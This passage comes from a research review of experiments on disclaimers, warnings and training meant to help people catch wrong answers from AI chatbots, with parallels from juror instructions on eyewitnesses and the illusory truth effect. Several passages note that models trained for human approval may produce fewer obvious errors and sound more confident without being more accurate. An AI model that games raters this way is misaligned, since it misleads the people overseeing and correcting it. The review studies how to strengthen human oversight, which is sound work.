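An earlier experiment was closer to a rater's job, used many more questions and included a fair number of correct answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 Americans each judged 18 answers drawn from 54 general questions. ChatGPT had written three answers to each question: a correct one (which the researchers checked), one with a subtle invention and one with an obvious one. For Napoleon's height, for example, the correct answer was about 5 feet 6 inches, the subtle invention 5 feet 4 inches and the obvious one 7 feet 2 inches.

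Half the participants saw a line beside every answer saying that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Everyone rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning unsure. They could also like, dislike or share each answer. The table shows the proportion of answers that people rated 4 or 5.

| | Correct answers | Subtly wrong answers | Obviously wrong answers |
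|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72.5% | 50.1% | 27.3% |
| Warning | 72.1% | 45.8% | 22.7% |

The warning lowered acceptance of both kinds of wrong answer by four or five points and left acceptance of correct answers almost unchanged. Its effect on average ratings differed significantly between correct and wrong answers. With the two kinds of wrong answer combined, d′ rose from 0.88 to 0.99, as calculated here, and c moved only from −0.15 to −0.09. When "unsure" is also counted as acceptance, d′ rises from 1.03 to 1.27.

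This is the best evidence so far that a one-line warning can improve discrimination without making people reject more right answers. But the effect is small. For the invented raters in the first section, a similar effect would lower the number of wrong answers approved from 55 to about 50 in 100. Nahar and colleagues stress that the task remained hard even with the warning.

Unlike in the first Bad News survey, the correct answers were not all common knowledge. About a fifth of the ratings of correct answers were "unsure", so general suspicion could have lowered belief in them, but it did not. The wrong answers were correct ones to which ChatGPT had been told to add made-up details, many of which would strike an attentive reader as odd. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the warning may have worked because their participants were good at telling truth from falsehood once they had a reason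 to try. Tulin's participants lacked that ability and were close to guessing.

A rater facing a model trained to win approval may fall somewhere between these two. Wen's trained models made fewer mistakes that stand out on a first reading, so a reminder to pay attention would probably help raters catch fewer errors than it did in Nahar's experiment.

With the warning, people disliked subtly wrong answers more often (30 percent, against 25 without it) and obviously wrong ones more often (52 against 44), while dislikes of correct answers stayed at 10 percent. Likes did not change significantly for any kind of answer. Nahar and colleagues modelled the like and dislike buttons on ChatGPT's, which collect feedback for improving the model. A developer who used only the likes would have gained little from the warning.

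It is also unclear what the warning added. According to the paper's ethics statement, all participants were told that the texts came from a machine and could contain made-up content. If they learned this before they started, the experiment compared a single notice with a reminder beside every answer. In that case, a warning might do more for people who had received no notice.

### Other trials with errors in the advice

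Tobias Peters and colleagues at TRR 318, a German research centre that studies explainable AI, also used both correct and incorrect advice. They asked some participants to question every piece of AI advice and gave others a neutral instruction. The instruction to be sceptical had hardly any effect on how people used the advice. However, an analysis based on signal detection theory showed that participants noticed and reacted when the AI began to make more errors.

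*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, a classroom experiment by Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), had a slightly more favourable result. In a Canadian university course on databases, 199 students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the help of a GPT-4 tutor. For half the students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them. The tutor handled the question badly, and revising lowered students' marks on average. Those who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark and the others 0.14 (p = .06). Because the help was mostly poor, a disclaimer that simply discouraged students from using the tutor would have produced the same result.

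*Warning people about the risk of AI error* has the same limitation in what it reports, but it also compares warned people with people who had no AI support. In a series of classification tasks, emphasising the risk of AI errors made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions and to adopt the AI's systematic mistakes. A general warning also made people less likely to adopt the systematic mistakes. But warned people with AI support still made more errors than people without it. A developer who shows raters an AI-written verdict with a warning may therefore get worse judgements than one who leaves the verdict out.

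The largest recent trial concerned flattery rather than factual mistakes. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second group's added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

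The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure. They did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. This resembles Spearing's finding that distrusting a source need not make its message less persuasive. A small benefit remains possible, because the intervals for people's belief that they were right extend to about 0.2 standard deviations in the helpful direction. The researchers had chosen 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting.

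Every participant spoke to the flattering chatbot, so the trial can't show how the warnings would affect trust in a chatbot that agreed with someone for good reasons. This matters for raters because they may also see answers that agree with their opinions. A warning against flattery should make them stricter only when the agreement is unjustified.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 medical conversations that included accurate and inaccurate advice. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. But the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and the disclaimers' wording changed between conversations. A difference between two conversations could therefore come from the medical problem or the advice rather than the disclaimer.

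### What the line asks people to do

A warning can change how people work without making them more accurate. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested a mathematics tutor on 252 Japanese pupils aged 12 and 13. Some read that the tutor could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while others read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages. Warned pupils asked the tutor for more hints, 1.09 per step against 0.75, but their error rates did not differ significantly. The tutor never made a mistake, so the experiment could not test whether the warning would help pupils spot one.

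Raters could react in a similar way if they can check an answer only by asking the model to explain it. A longer explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. A disclaimer that names an independent check, such as opening the cited source, would avoid this problem.

People also seem to prefer specific wording. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that respondents, most of whom already knew that AI makes errors, rated vague phrases like "AI can make mistakes" poorly. They responded better to direct requests such as "double-check for accuracy". These were opinions about wording, so they don't show which wording helps people catch more errors. Bo's disclaimer asked people to verify the advice, but Kıyak's also told students to check important information, and Peters's call for scepticism asked people to question everything. Asking people to check seems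 to help only when they have a way to do so.

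## Training people in how AI systems fail

A disclaimer only reminds people that an answer may be wrong. Training can also explain why AI systems make mistakes, show examples and teach ways of checking. The few experiments on such training range from a four-minute reading to a 20-hour course. General lessons have not clearly made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail has helped in some tasks, though such advice goes out of date when the errors change.

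### A short lesson for school students

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave eight maths and logic puzzles to 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and students decided whether to use its answer. Four of the answers were wrong.

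Before the puzzles, 19 randomly chosen students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a lesson. It explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, showed screenshots of its mistakes, and pointed out that it sounds confident even when it is wrong. It also gave tips, such as asking for the reasoning and checking facts elsewhere. The other 17 students read only a brief introduction to what ChatGPT is useful for. The table also includes discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), calculated here from the published averages.

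| Text read before the puzzles | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

Students who had read the lesson rejected significantly more right answers (p = .025). They also accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance, because with so few students the results are compatible with anything from a 27-percentage-point decrease to a 13-point increase. The drop in d′ could also be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that the lesson made students stricter.

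General distrust could explain Puppart and Aru's result. If the lesson had only raised the students' threshold for accepting an answer, they would have accepted about 70 percent of right answers and 42 percent of wrong ones, and the actual figures are close enough to these for chance to explain the difference. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because general distrust should also have reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but that acceptance did fall, by seven points.

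The lesson warned students that ChatGPT can fail at even simple maths and logic. But every puzzle in the test was a maths or logic problem, so the warning applied equally to right and wrong answers. To tell them apart, students had to follow the reasoning in the screenshots, where some errors were obvious. One solution concluded that an object weighed −200 grams, and another implied that 26 and 22 are divisible by five. More than half of the students accepted each of these answers.

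The lesson does not seem to have made students read the solutions more carefully, since both groups took about 1.6 minutes to decide on each one. Students who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on right answers rejected more of them, so taking longer was not a clear sign of better judgement. When students rejected a wrong answer, they then chose another wrong one about two-thirds of the time, so many had rejected it without being able to solve the puzzle.

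The researchers excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. A developer can't so easily exclude raters who rush, and a lesson may do less for people who skim it. But Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice, so short lessons may not always make people reject right answers.

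### Longer courses

More training does not make people immune to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT and conventional resources. Half of the physicians received error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

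Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9 percent on a scale covering diagnoses, use of evidence and recommended next steps, compared with 73.3 percent for those given suggestions with planted errors. The statistically adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. First-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1 percent of cases with planted errors.

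These averages include the three cases the researchers had not altered. If both groups did equally well on those, physicians got the altered cases right only about 62 percent of the time. Participants were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and about 70 percent of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors.

The trial shows that trained people remain vulnerable. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every physician had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done much worse. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from physicians losing good advice on the altered cases rather than believing bad advice.

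*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) did include an untrained group, and its results were more hopeful. The study tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15 on how language models work and fail. In small groups, pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary. This practice made the workshop closer to active inoculation than a text would be.

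Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem. Half of these prompts left out important information and usually led to poor answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
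| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils from the workshop also distinguished more sharply between answers to complete and incomplete prompts when judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their d′ for telling the prompts themselves apart was 0.53, against 0.28 for the other pupils, but this difference was not significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed, rather than notice more of them.

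The researchers could not assign pupils to the workshop individually, so they assigned whole classes according to the timetable. In addition, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to the training. The pupils' task was also easier than a rater's in one respect. An answer to an incomplete prompt tends to be vague or generic, and a follow-up question can often improve it. But a persuasive wrong answer looks complete, and asking the same model about it may only produce more persuasive arguments for it.

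People's own impressions are a poor way to find out whether training has worked. The Estonian students who had read the lesson felt better informed about using ChatGPT wisely, although they had become more likely to reject its right answers. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI did not predict how they used the chatbot. In a study led by Aalto University, the more AI-literate people considered themselves, the more they overestimated their performance with ChatGPT. A developer who trains raters would therefore need to test them on answers already known to be right or wrong.

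### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Training can change people's attitudes without changing their decisions, or change their decisions without making them check anything. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish three things that experiments often run together:

- Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking.
- Verification is checking the answer against another source. People may attempt this and still miss the error.
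- Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

Most of the reviewed experiments measured reliance but not scepticism or verification. If people keep accepting wrong answers, it is hard to know whether they never doubted the answers, doubted them but didn't check, or checked and found nothing. Each problem needs a different remedy. Raters who never doubt an answer might benefit from a warning, while raters who check without success need better sources, more time or more knowledge.

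Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish general warnings that errors are possible from targeted warnings about which kinds of content are more likely to be wrong. Their review found targeted warnings more promising than general ones like ChatGPT's disclaimer. General warnings may even do harm. According to TRR 318, telling participants to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance in Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025).

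Stating an error rate makes a warning more targeted, but it does not tell people where the errors are. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 Spanish-speaking students classified images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI gave wrong advice on every sample with 40 percent dark cells and correct advice on all the others.

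Some students had read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. They misclassified 13 percent of the samples on which it gave wrong advice, compared with 29 percent among students who had read nothing about its accuracy. A third group had read the equivalent statement that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct, and misclassified 20 percent of those samples.

The warning did not make students much more likely to reject right advice. On samples with 60 percent dark cells, which were about as hard to classify, students who had read about the 20 percent error rate made mistakes 7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those given no information. If agreement with the AI counts as acceptance, d′ rises from about 2.2 without the information to 2.6 with it. However, the two groups' error rates differed significantly only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials.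 Students could also check each recommendation just by looking at the picture, which raters usually can't do.

### Telling people where a system fails

The review's evidence for targeted warnings comes mainly from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The study recruited 225 online workers for three classification tasks. In each task, one group worked alone, a second saw an AI's suggested label, and a third saw the suggested label and, on certain items, a "behaviour description". For example, workers might read that the AI was only 20 percent accurate for this type of item, or that it often confused two categories.

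Everyone labelled 30 items. The researchers set the AI's suggestions to be right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one difficult group and one of the five in another. Only items in the difficult groups had descriptions. The last column of the table gives the difference in overall accuracy between people who saw descriptions and people who worked alone, with 95 percent intervals.

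| Task | Difficult groups | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Very short reviews; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points higher |
| Naming bird species | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points higher |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |

People given the descriptions along with the AI's suggestions had significantly higher overall accuracy than people with no AI in only two of the three tasks. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people given the AI's suggestions alone in any of the tasks. Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless credit the descriptions with improvements in all three.

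The descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI on only one type of item, the woodpeckers. People who worked alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. Those who saw only the AI's suggestions made errors by following them, and the descriptions prevented this. With the satellite images, people were about 90 percent accurate on their own and noticed the AI's errors without the descriptions.

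The most instructive failure was on the fake reviews, where descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on either difficult group. A review could only be truthful or deceptive, so when the AI was right on about 20 percent of reviews of a certain type, people could have been right on about 80 percent by always choosing the opposite. Cabrera and colleagues think that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Raters might need to be told explicitly what to do, as well as that a certain type of answer is often wrong.

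Much of the overall gain seems to have come from the ordinary items, where people relied more on the AI when descriptions marked its weak spots elsewhere. This explanation is uncertain because the two AI groups did not differ significantly on these items. If it is right, a warning about one kind of answer may make raters trust all other answers more. That extra trust would have helped in this experiment, where the AI was right about 95 percent of the ordinary items, but it would do harm if the unmarked answers contained many errors.

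In principle, a targeted warning can be very effective. Someone who rejected every suggestion with a description and accepted all the others, without examining any items, would accept 19 of the AI's 22 right suggestions and only one of its eight wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2.

### Learning from being fooled

Another proposal is to let people experience AI failures for themselves. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that learners go through three phases. At first they are impressed and trust the AI too much. Then it fails in a way that matters to them, for example by inventing a reference they have used in their own work. Finally they learn to judge, task by task, whether to accept an answer, verify it or ask a human expert. Komissarov compares the failure to a weakened virus, and holds that instruction alone cannot replace experiencing it.

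The data come from an online programming course with 57 students, in which an AI voice assistant was a co-instructor. Komissarov describes two of the students. One let an AI design a whole application, which then produced wrong results during a live demonstration. The student called this "humiliating", and afterwards designed the structure independently and wrote tests for the AI's code. An AI extensively praised the other student's statistical method, but a classmate immediately spotted a basic flaw in it. From then on, the student whose method was praised asked the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking for its approval.

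These stories illustrate the idea but can't show that it works. The course had no control group and no validated measure of how well students judged AI answers, and Komissarov, who taught it, acknowledges that someone looking for the three phases may notice mainly the cases that fit. The paper offers a theory to be tested and calls for a randomised trial that compares experience-based teaching with ordinary instruction and with no teaching, tracks how people actually use AI after a delay, and tests whether any benefit extends to other kinds of failure.

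The claim that instruction cannot replace experience does not follow from McGuire's work. Komissarov likens telling students about AI errors to McGuire's supporting arguments, which gave little protection. But the students McGuire successfully inoculated had only read opposing arguments and their refutations, and had not been fooled first. The Estonian lesson showed students screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes and explained them, so it was more like those refutations than like supporting arguments.

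Other experiments give the proposal some indirect support. Adding an activity strengthened the protection against the sunscreen article, and feedback improved judgements in the Bad News experiments and in Jones's conversations with AI assistants.

That feedback covered both true and false material, so people should probably also see the AI succeed. Puppart and Aru cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed them. Practising only on failures could teach raters to reject everything.

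### Two prebunks for the same wrong answer

An invented example shows how general and targeted prebunking differ in practice. A user asks whether taking vitamin C every day prevents colds. The chatbot confidently says that it does and cites a trial. In that trial, people who took vitamin C had slightly shorter colds but caught just as many. A developer could prepare raters for this answer in either of two ways:

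| | General prebunk | Targeted prebunk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Answers can sound certain and still be wrong. | This model often cites studies that measured something other than what it claims. |
| Weakened example | An answer states confidently that Sydney is the capital of Australia. | An answer says that walking prevents back pain, but the study it cites found only that walkers recovered sooner. |
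| Explanation | Confident wording is not evidence, so judge the content. | Recovering sooner is different from avoiding the pain, so open the source and compare what it measured with the claim. |

After the general prebunk, a rater may feel less sure about the vitamin C answer but still has to work out what is wrong with it, and has just as much reason to doubt a correct answer written in the same tone. After the targeted prebunk, the rater opens the trial, sees that it measured the length of colds, and rejects the answer. A correct answer with a suitable source passes the same check.

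A later version of the chatbot might make the same claim but cite a trial that did find fewer colds, though only among marathon runners. A rater who has learned to compare what the study measured with the claim would find that they match. The targeted prebunk would no longer help, and it might make the rater more confident in the wrong answer, because the answer passed the check. If the chatbot instead offered a plausible explanation with no citation, the rater would have no source to open.

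Earlier experiments give reason to take this problem seriously. In McGuire's experiments, refutations alone did not protect people against new arguments, and in Wen's, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first.

If the AI's eight errors in Cabrera's study had been spread evenly over all 30 items instead of concentrated in the difficult groups, someone who still rejected only the items with descriptions would have accepted two-thirds of the right suggestions and two-thirds of the wrong ones. Their d′ would have fallen from about 2.2 to zero, even though the AI made the same number of errors.

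A developer could broaden the advice, for example by asking raters to check whether the source supports the whole claim, including the people it covers. Raters would then catch both vitamin C answers, but they would take longer and have less idea where to look first. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions whenever a developer updates a model. To write them, the developer would first have to find out how the new version fails, using people or tests that its persuasive wrong answers do not fool.

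## Warnings about confident witnesses and fluent statements

Courts have warned jurors about persuasive mistakes for decades. A juror judging an eyewitness's identification did not see the crime, and a rater often doesn't know the right answer, so both may rely on how sure the speaker sounds. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, report that 995 of the 3,676 exonerations in a US registry involved a mistaken identification. Memory researchers have studied a related error, in which a statement seems truer to people because they have encountered it before and find it easier to take in. Experiments in both fields have tested warnings about confidence and fluency, which also make wrong AI answers persuasive.

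### The Henderson instruction

In July 2012, after *State v. Henderson*, the New Jersey courts issued a new instruction for judges to read to juries. The judge explains that memory does not work like a video recording and lists things that can make an identification less reliable, such as stress, distance, poor lighting or a visible weapon. The instruction also covers police procedure. For example, a lineup should have at least six people or photographs, and the officer in charge should not know which one is the suspect. The judge also tells jurors that a witness's certainty, "standing alone, may not be an indication of the reliability of the identification".

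Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 online participants a video of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the version with a strong identification, the officer did not know who the suspect was, warned the witness that the culprit might not be in the lineup, and showed eight photographs. In the version with a weak identification, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no warning, showed five photographs and afterwards confirmed the witness's choice. The judge then read either the New Jersey instruction or a short standard one based on Florida's.

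The table shows how many participants voted to convict. For discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), both calculated for this report, a vote to convict counts as accepting the identification. Accepting it counts as correct only when the evidence was strong.

| Instruction | Convicted on strong evidence | Convicted on weak evidence | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
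| New Jersey | 12% | 9% | 0.17 | 1.26 |

The New Jersey instruction more than halved convictions but reduced them by the same 14 percentage points whether the evidence was strong or weak. Jurors became much less willing to convict without clearly getting better at judging the evidence. A moderate improvement is still possible, because the 95 percent interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.6 to 0.7.

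Jurors said they had understood the instruction, and some of the flaws were easy to spot, such as five photographs where the judge had just said there should be six. Papailiou and colleagues offer several explanations. The New Jersey instruction took about 15 minutes to read, three times as long as the standard one, and its length may have made eyewitness error seem more important in general. Some of its advice was vague, with no indication of how much stress counts as "high". Jurors may also have taken the time the judge spent on the subject as a sign that this witness was unreliable. Raters could similarly take a warning beside an answer as a hint that the developer thinks the answer is wrong.

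Papailiou and colleagues suggest that judges could leave out the lineup warnings when the police had followed good procedures. In their experiment, the conviction rate would then have been 26 percent on strong evidence and 9 percent on weak evidence, a d′ of 0.70. But the jurors would have learned nothing, because the judge would have sorted the good lineups from the bad for them, as fact-checkers did for readers of labelled headlines.

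Other experiments with such instructions have also been disappointing. The older Telfaire instruction, from the 1970s, is a shorter list of things to consider. In a test by Edith Greene, it cut convictions on strong evidence from 41 to 7 percent, while only about 3 percent of jurors convicted on weak evidence. Jurors who heard it therefore distinguished less between the two. *Henderson Instructions* (Dillon, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested the New Jersey instruction on 468 people and found general scepticism about identifications that did not carry over to their verdicts. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, 79 mock juries discussed a case, and the instruction did not affect their verdicts. These juries were already sensitive to how well the police had run the identification, so Papailiou's jurors may have been unusually poor at noticing it.

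Jones, Bergold and Penrod found that instructions helped only when the researchers combined many factors to create extremely good or extremely poor identifications. So a warning may work best on answers with several obvious faults, which raters are already least likely to miss.

### Instructions that improved discrimination

The most successful teaching aid is the I-I-Eye method. *The Interview-Identification-Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (2013), published in The Jury Expert, describes its developers' first test of the method. Before reading a trial transcript, 293 students viewed 24 slides. One group learned to examine how the police had interviewed the witness, then how they had run the lineup, and finally the conditions at the crime scene. Their slides gave examples of good and bad practice, such as open and leading questions. A second group learned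 five factors from a 1972 Supreme Court case, *Neil v. Biggers*, including the witness's view of the culprit and confidence at the lineup. A third group read about a juror's general duties.

*Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) tested a different kind of training on 411 British adults, who read a short murder case with two eyewitnesses. In the weak version, one witness named the defendant only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. Some participants first read a judge's "training direction", which explained how later information can change a memory and described experiments in which this had happened. Others read a basic warning that convincing witnesses can be wrong, or no direction at all.

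The table leaves out the basic warning, which did not significantly change verdicts. The last two columns are again calculated from the conviction rates.

| Guidance | Convicted on strong evidence | Convicted on weak evidence | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's duties | 30% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| *Biggers* factors | 27% | 36% | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| I-I-Eye | 55% | 16% | 1.12 | 0.43 |
| Helm, no direction | 72.1% | 41.2% | 0.81 | −0.18 |
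| Helm, training direction | 73.3% | 23.5% | 1.34 | 0.05 |

Both treatments reduced convictions on weak evidence without reducing them on strong evidence. The I-I-Eye slides also raised convictions on strong evidence, which greater suspicion alone could not have done. Helm's result is less certain because the difference in the training direction's effect between weak and strong evidence was not quite significant (p = .096).

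The *Biggers* group shows why it matters which cues people learn. The strong and weak transcripts differed in how the police had questioned the witness and run the lineup, but the witness's view, attention and confidence at the lineup were the same in both. Jurors who concentrated on those factors therefore had nothing to help them tell the transcripts apart. Raters warned about confidence have the same problem when every answer sounds confident.

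The New Jersey instruction named the relevant police errors, and Papailiou's trial contained many of the same errors as the I-I-Eye transcripts, so the difference in results must have another cause. Length probably doesn't explain it, since later I-I-Eye groups spent 15 minutes on the slides, about as long as the New Jersey judge spoke. But the I-I-Eye group received its guidance before the evidence and learned an order in which to examine it. In the full method, people presume an identification is wrong if the police seriously mishandled it, unless there is a good reason to trust it. The New Jersey judge gave a long list of factors and left jurors to decide how much each one mattered.

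Early timing alone is not enough, because Helm's basic warning also came before the evidence. Her training direction added reasons and examples. This direction also came from a judge, yet it did not lower convictions when the evidence was strong, which casts some doubt on the idea that jurors treat a judge's warning as a hint about the witness.

Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*, had judges briefly explain why jurors should discount a witness's confidence in court and look at the witness's confidence during the police lineup. In an experiment with 2,911 people, jurors were better at telling reliable witnesses from unreliable ones when the judge both gave these reasons and told them directly what to consider. In *Keep it simple*, short directives from an expert about when to trust confidence worked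 better than excerpts from the Henderson instruction.

*Educating jurors about eyewitness testimony in criminal cases*, an Atlas of Science article by the I-I-Eye method's developers, reports two further successes. With other evidence of guilt added to the case, trained participants convicted 55 percent of the time on strong eyewitness evidence and 33 percent on weak. With forensic evidence as well, the figures were 59 and 31 percent. *Improving the evaluation of eyewitness evidence in legal decision-making*, by another team (Saraiva, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2022), reports more mixed results from two experiments with over 300 people each. The aid helped people recognise strong cases but did little when the evidence was weak. A version with an active component worked no better than the passive one, so having people do something during training does not always improve their judgement.

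A rater trained with a similar aid might approve more right answers but still accept persuasive wrong ones. The successful experiments also tested people on the kinds of flaw they had just learned about. Helm's training direction dealt with memories altered by later information, which was the flaw in her weak case.

### When confidence is a useful cue

Warnings about confident witnesses assume that confidence says little about accuracy. More recent research has complicated that view. Wixted and Wells (2017) argued that a witness's confidence is a good guide when the police record it at the first identification, under fair conditions. Helm and Chen give approximate averages from 15 studies:

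| Witness's confidence | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 65% |
| 30–40% | 75% |
| 50–60% | 80% |
| 70–80% | 90% |
| 90–100% | over 95% |

Confidence in court is a poorer guide because it can grow after the lineup, for example when an officer tells the witness they picked the right person. Judicature's *Judging Eyewitness Evidence* (2020) describes a study of people whom DNA evidence had cleared after an average of 15 years in prison. Almost all the eyewitnesses were completely certain at trial, but most had lacked confidence at the first lineup. Jurors who ignored confidence altogether would have missed that early doubt.

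The Henderson instruction mentions research linking high confidence to accuracy but says confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator". Many experts would now qualify this. *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2024) reports that experts acknowledged initial confidence can be informative if the police have run the lineup properly. A warning can become outdated when the evidence about a cue changes.

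Helm and Chen tested whether people could learn to make better use of a witness's confidence. They had filmed witnesses who tried to identify a thief from a video, so they knew which identifications were right. Each of 487 Americans then watched two correct and two mistaken witnesses. Some first read a warning that a convincing witness may be wrong. Others read that highly confident witnesses are right about 95 percent of the time and those with low confidence about 65 percent, benchmarks based on the averages above.

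Overall, people accepted 78 percent of correct identifications and 37 percent of mistaken ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Neither the warning nor the benchmarks significantly changed how accurately people judged either kind of identification, or how they used the witnesses' confidence. The warning seemed to make people slightly more sceptical of both correct and mistaken witnesses, while the benchmarks seemed to make them accept more correct ones. *Effects of Jury Warnings on Perceptions of Eyewitness Credibility and Defendant Guilt* (Pennekamp and Rubínová, 2025) also found that warnings about confidence and accuracy had no effect on mock jurors' judgements.

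The warning might have done harm if it had persuaded people to disregard confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, correct witnesses rated their confidence at 84 on average in one set of videos and 77 in the other, while mistaken witnesses averaged 58 and 53. Someone who judged by these ratings alone could have reached a d′ of roughly 1.6 in the first set and 1.0 in the second (calculated for this report). These figures are imprecise because each set had only 20 identifications, but they suggest that people could have judged about as well from confidence alone as they did from the whole testimony.

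People who judged at least three of the four witnesses correctly tended to write about what the witnesses had said, such as how well they saw the thief or how hard they found the choice. Less accurate people wrote more about how detailed or hesitant the account was. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that asking raters to note where an answer expresses doubt and disregard how polished or detailed it sounds would be more useful than telling them to "ignore confidence".

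Rathi and colleagues found that some AI models are wrong far more often than others when they sound certain, so a single warning about confidence cannot suit every model. Developers could give raters measured error rates for each model, though Helm and Chen's benchmarks show that people may not use such figures.

Training on human approval may also make a model's wording more confident without making its answers more accurate, much as an officer's praise affects a witness. Police can avoid this problem by recording the witness's confidence before anyone comments on the choice, but raters normally see only answers from a model that has already been through such training. The jurors in these experiments also heard how the police had obtained the identification. Raters rarely get a reliable account of how a model produced its answer, so they have to check the sources or the facts instead.

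### Repeated and fluent statements

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. Hassan and Barber (2021) write in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that researchers usually attribute it to fluency. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together.

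In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate the same statements mixed with new ones. The illusory truth effect is the difference between their truth ratings for repeated and new statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations.

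Unlike a count of accepted falsehoods, the difference between belief ratings for repeated and new statements would not change if a warning made people equally suspicious of every statement, because both ratings would fall by the same amount. But a smaller difference does not prove that people have become better at telling true statements from false ones. Repetition raises belief in true statements about as much as in false ones, so people who stop relying on it become more accurate only if the repeated statements are no more likely to be true than the new ones.

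Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020), in *Only half of what I'll tell you is true*, noticed that many experimenters had routinely told participants in advance that some statements would be false. Their tests of this practice found that a warning before the first reading reduced the illusory truth effect, but a warning just before the later ratings did not. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes an experiment with students that also found a smaller effect when the warning came before the first reading.

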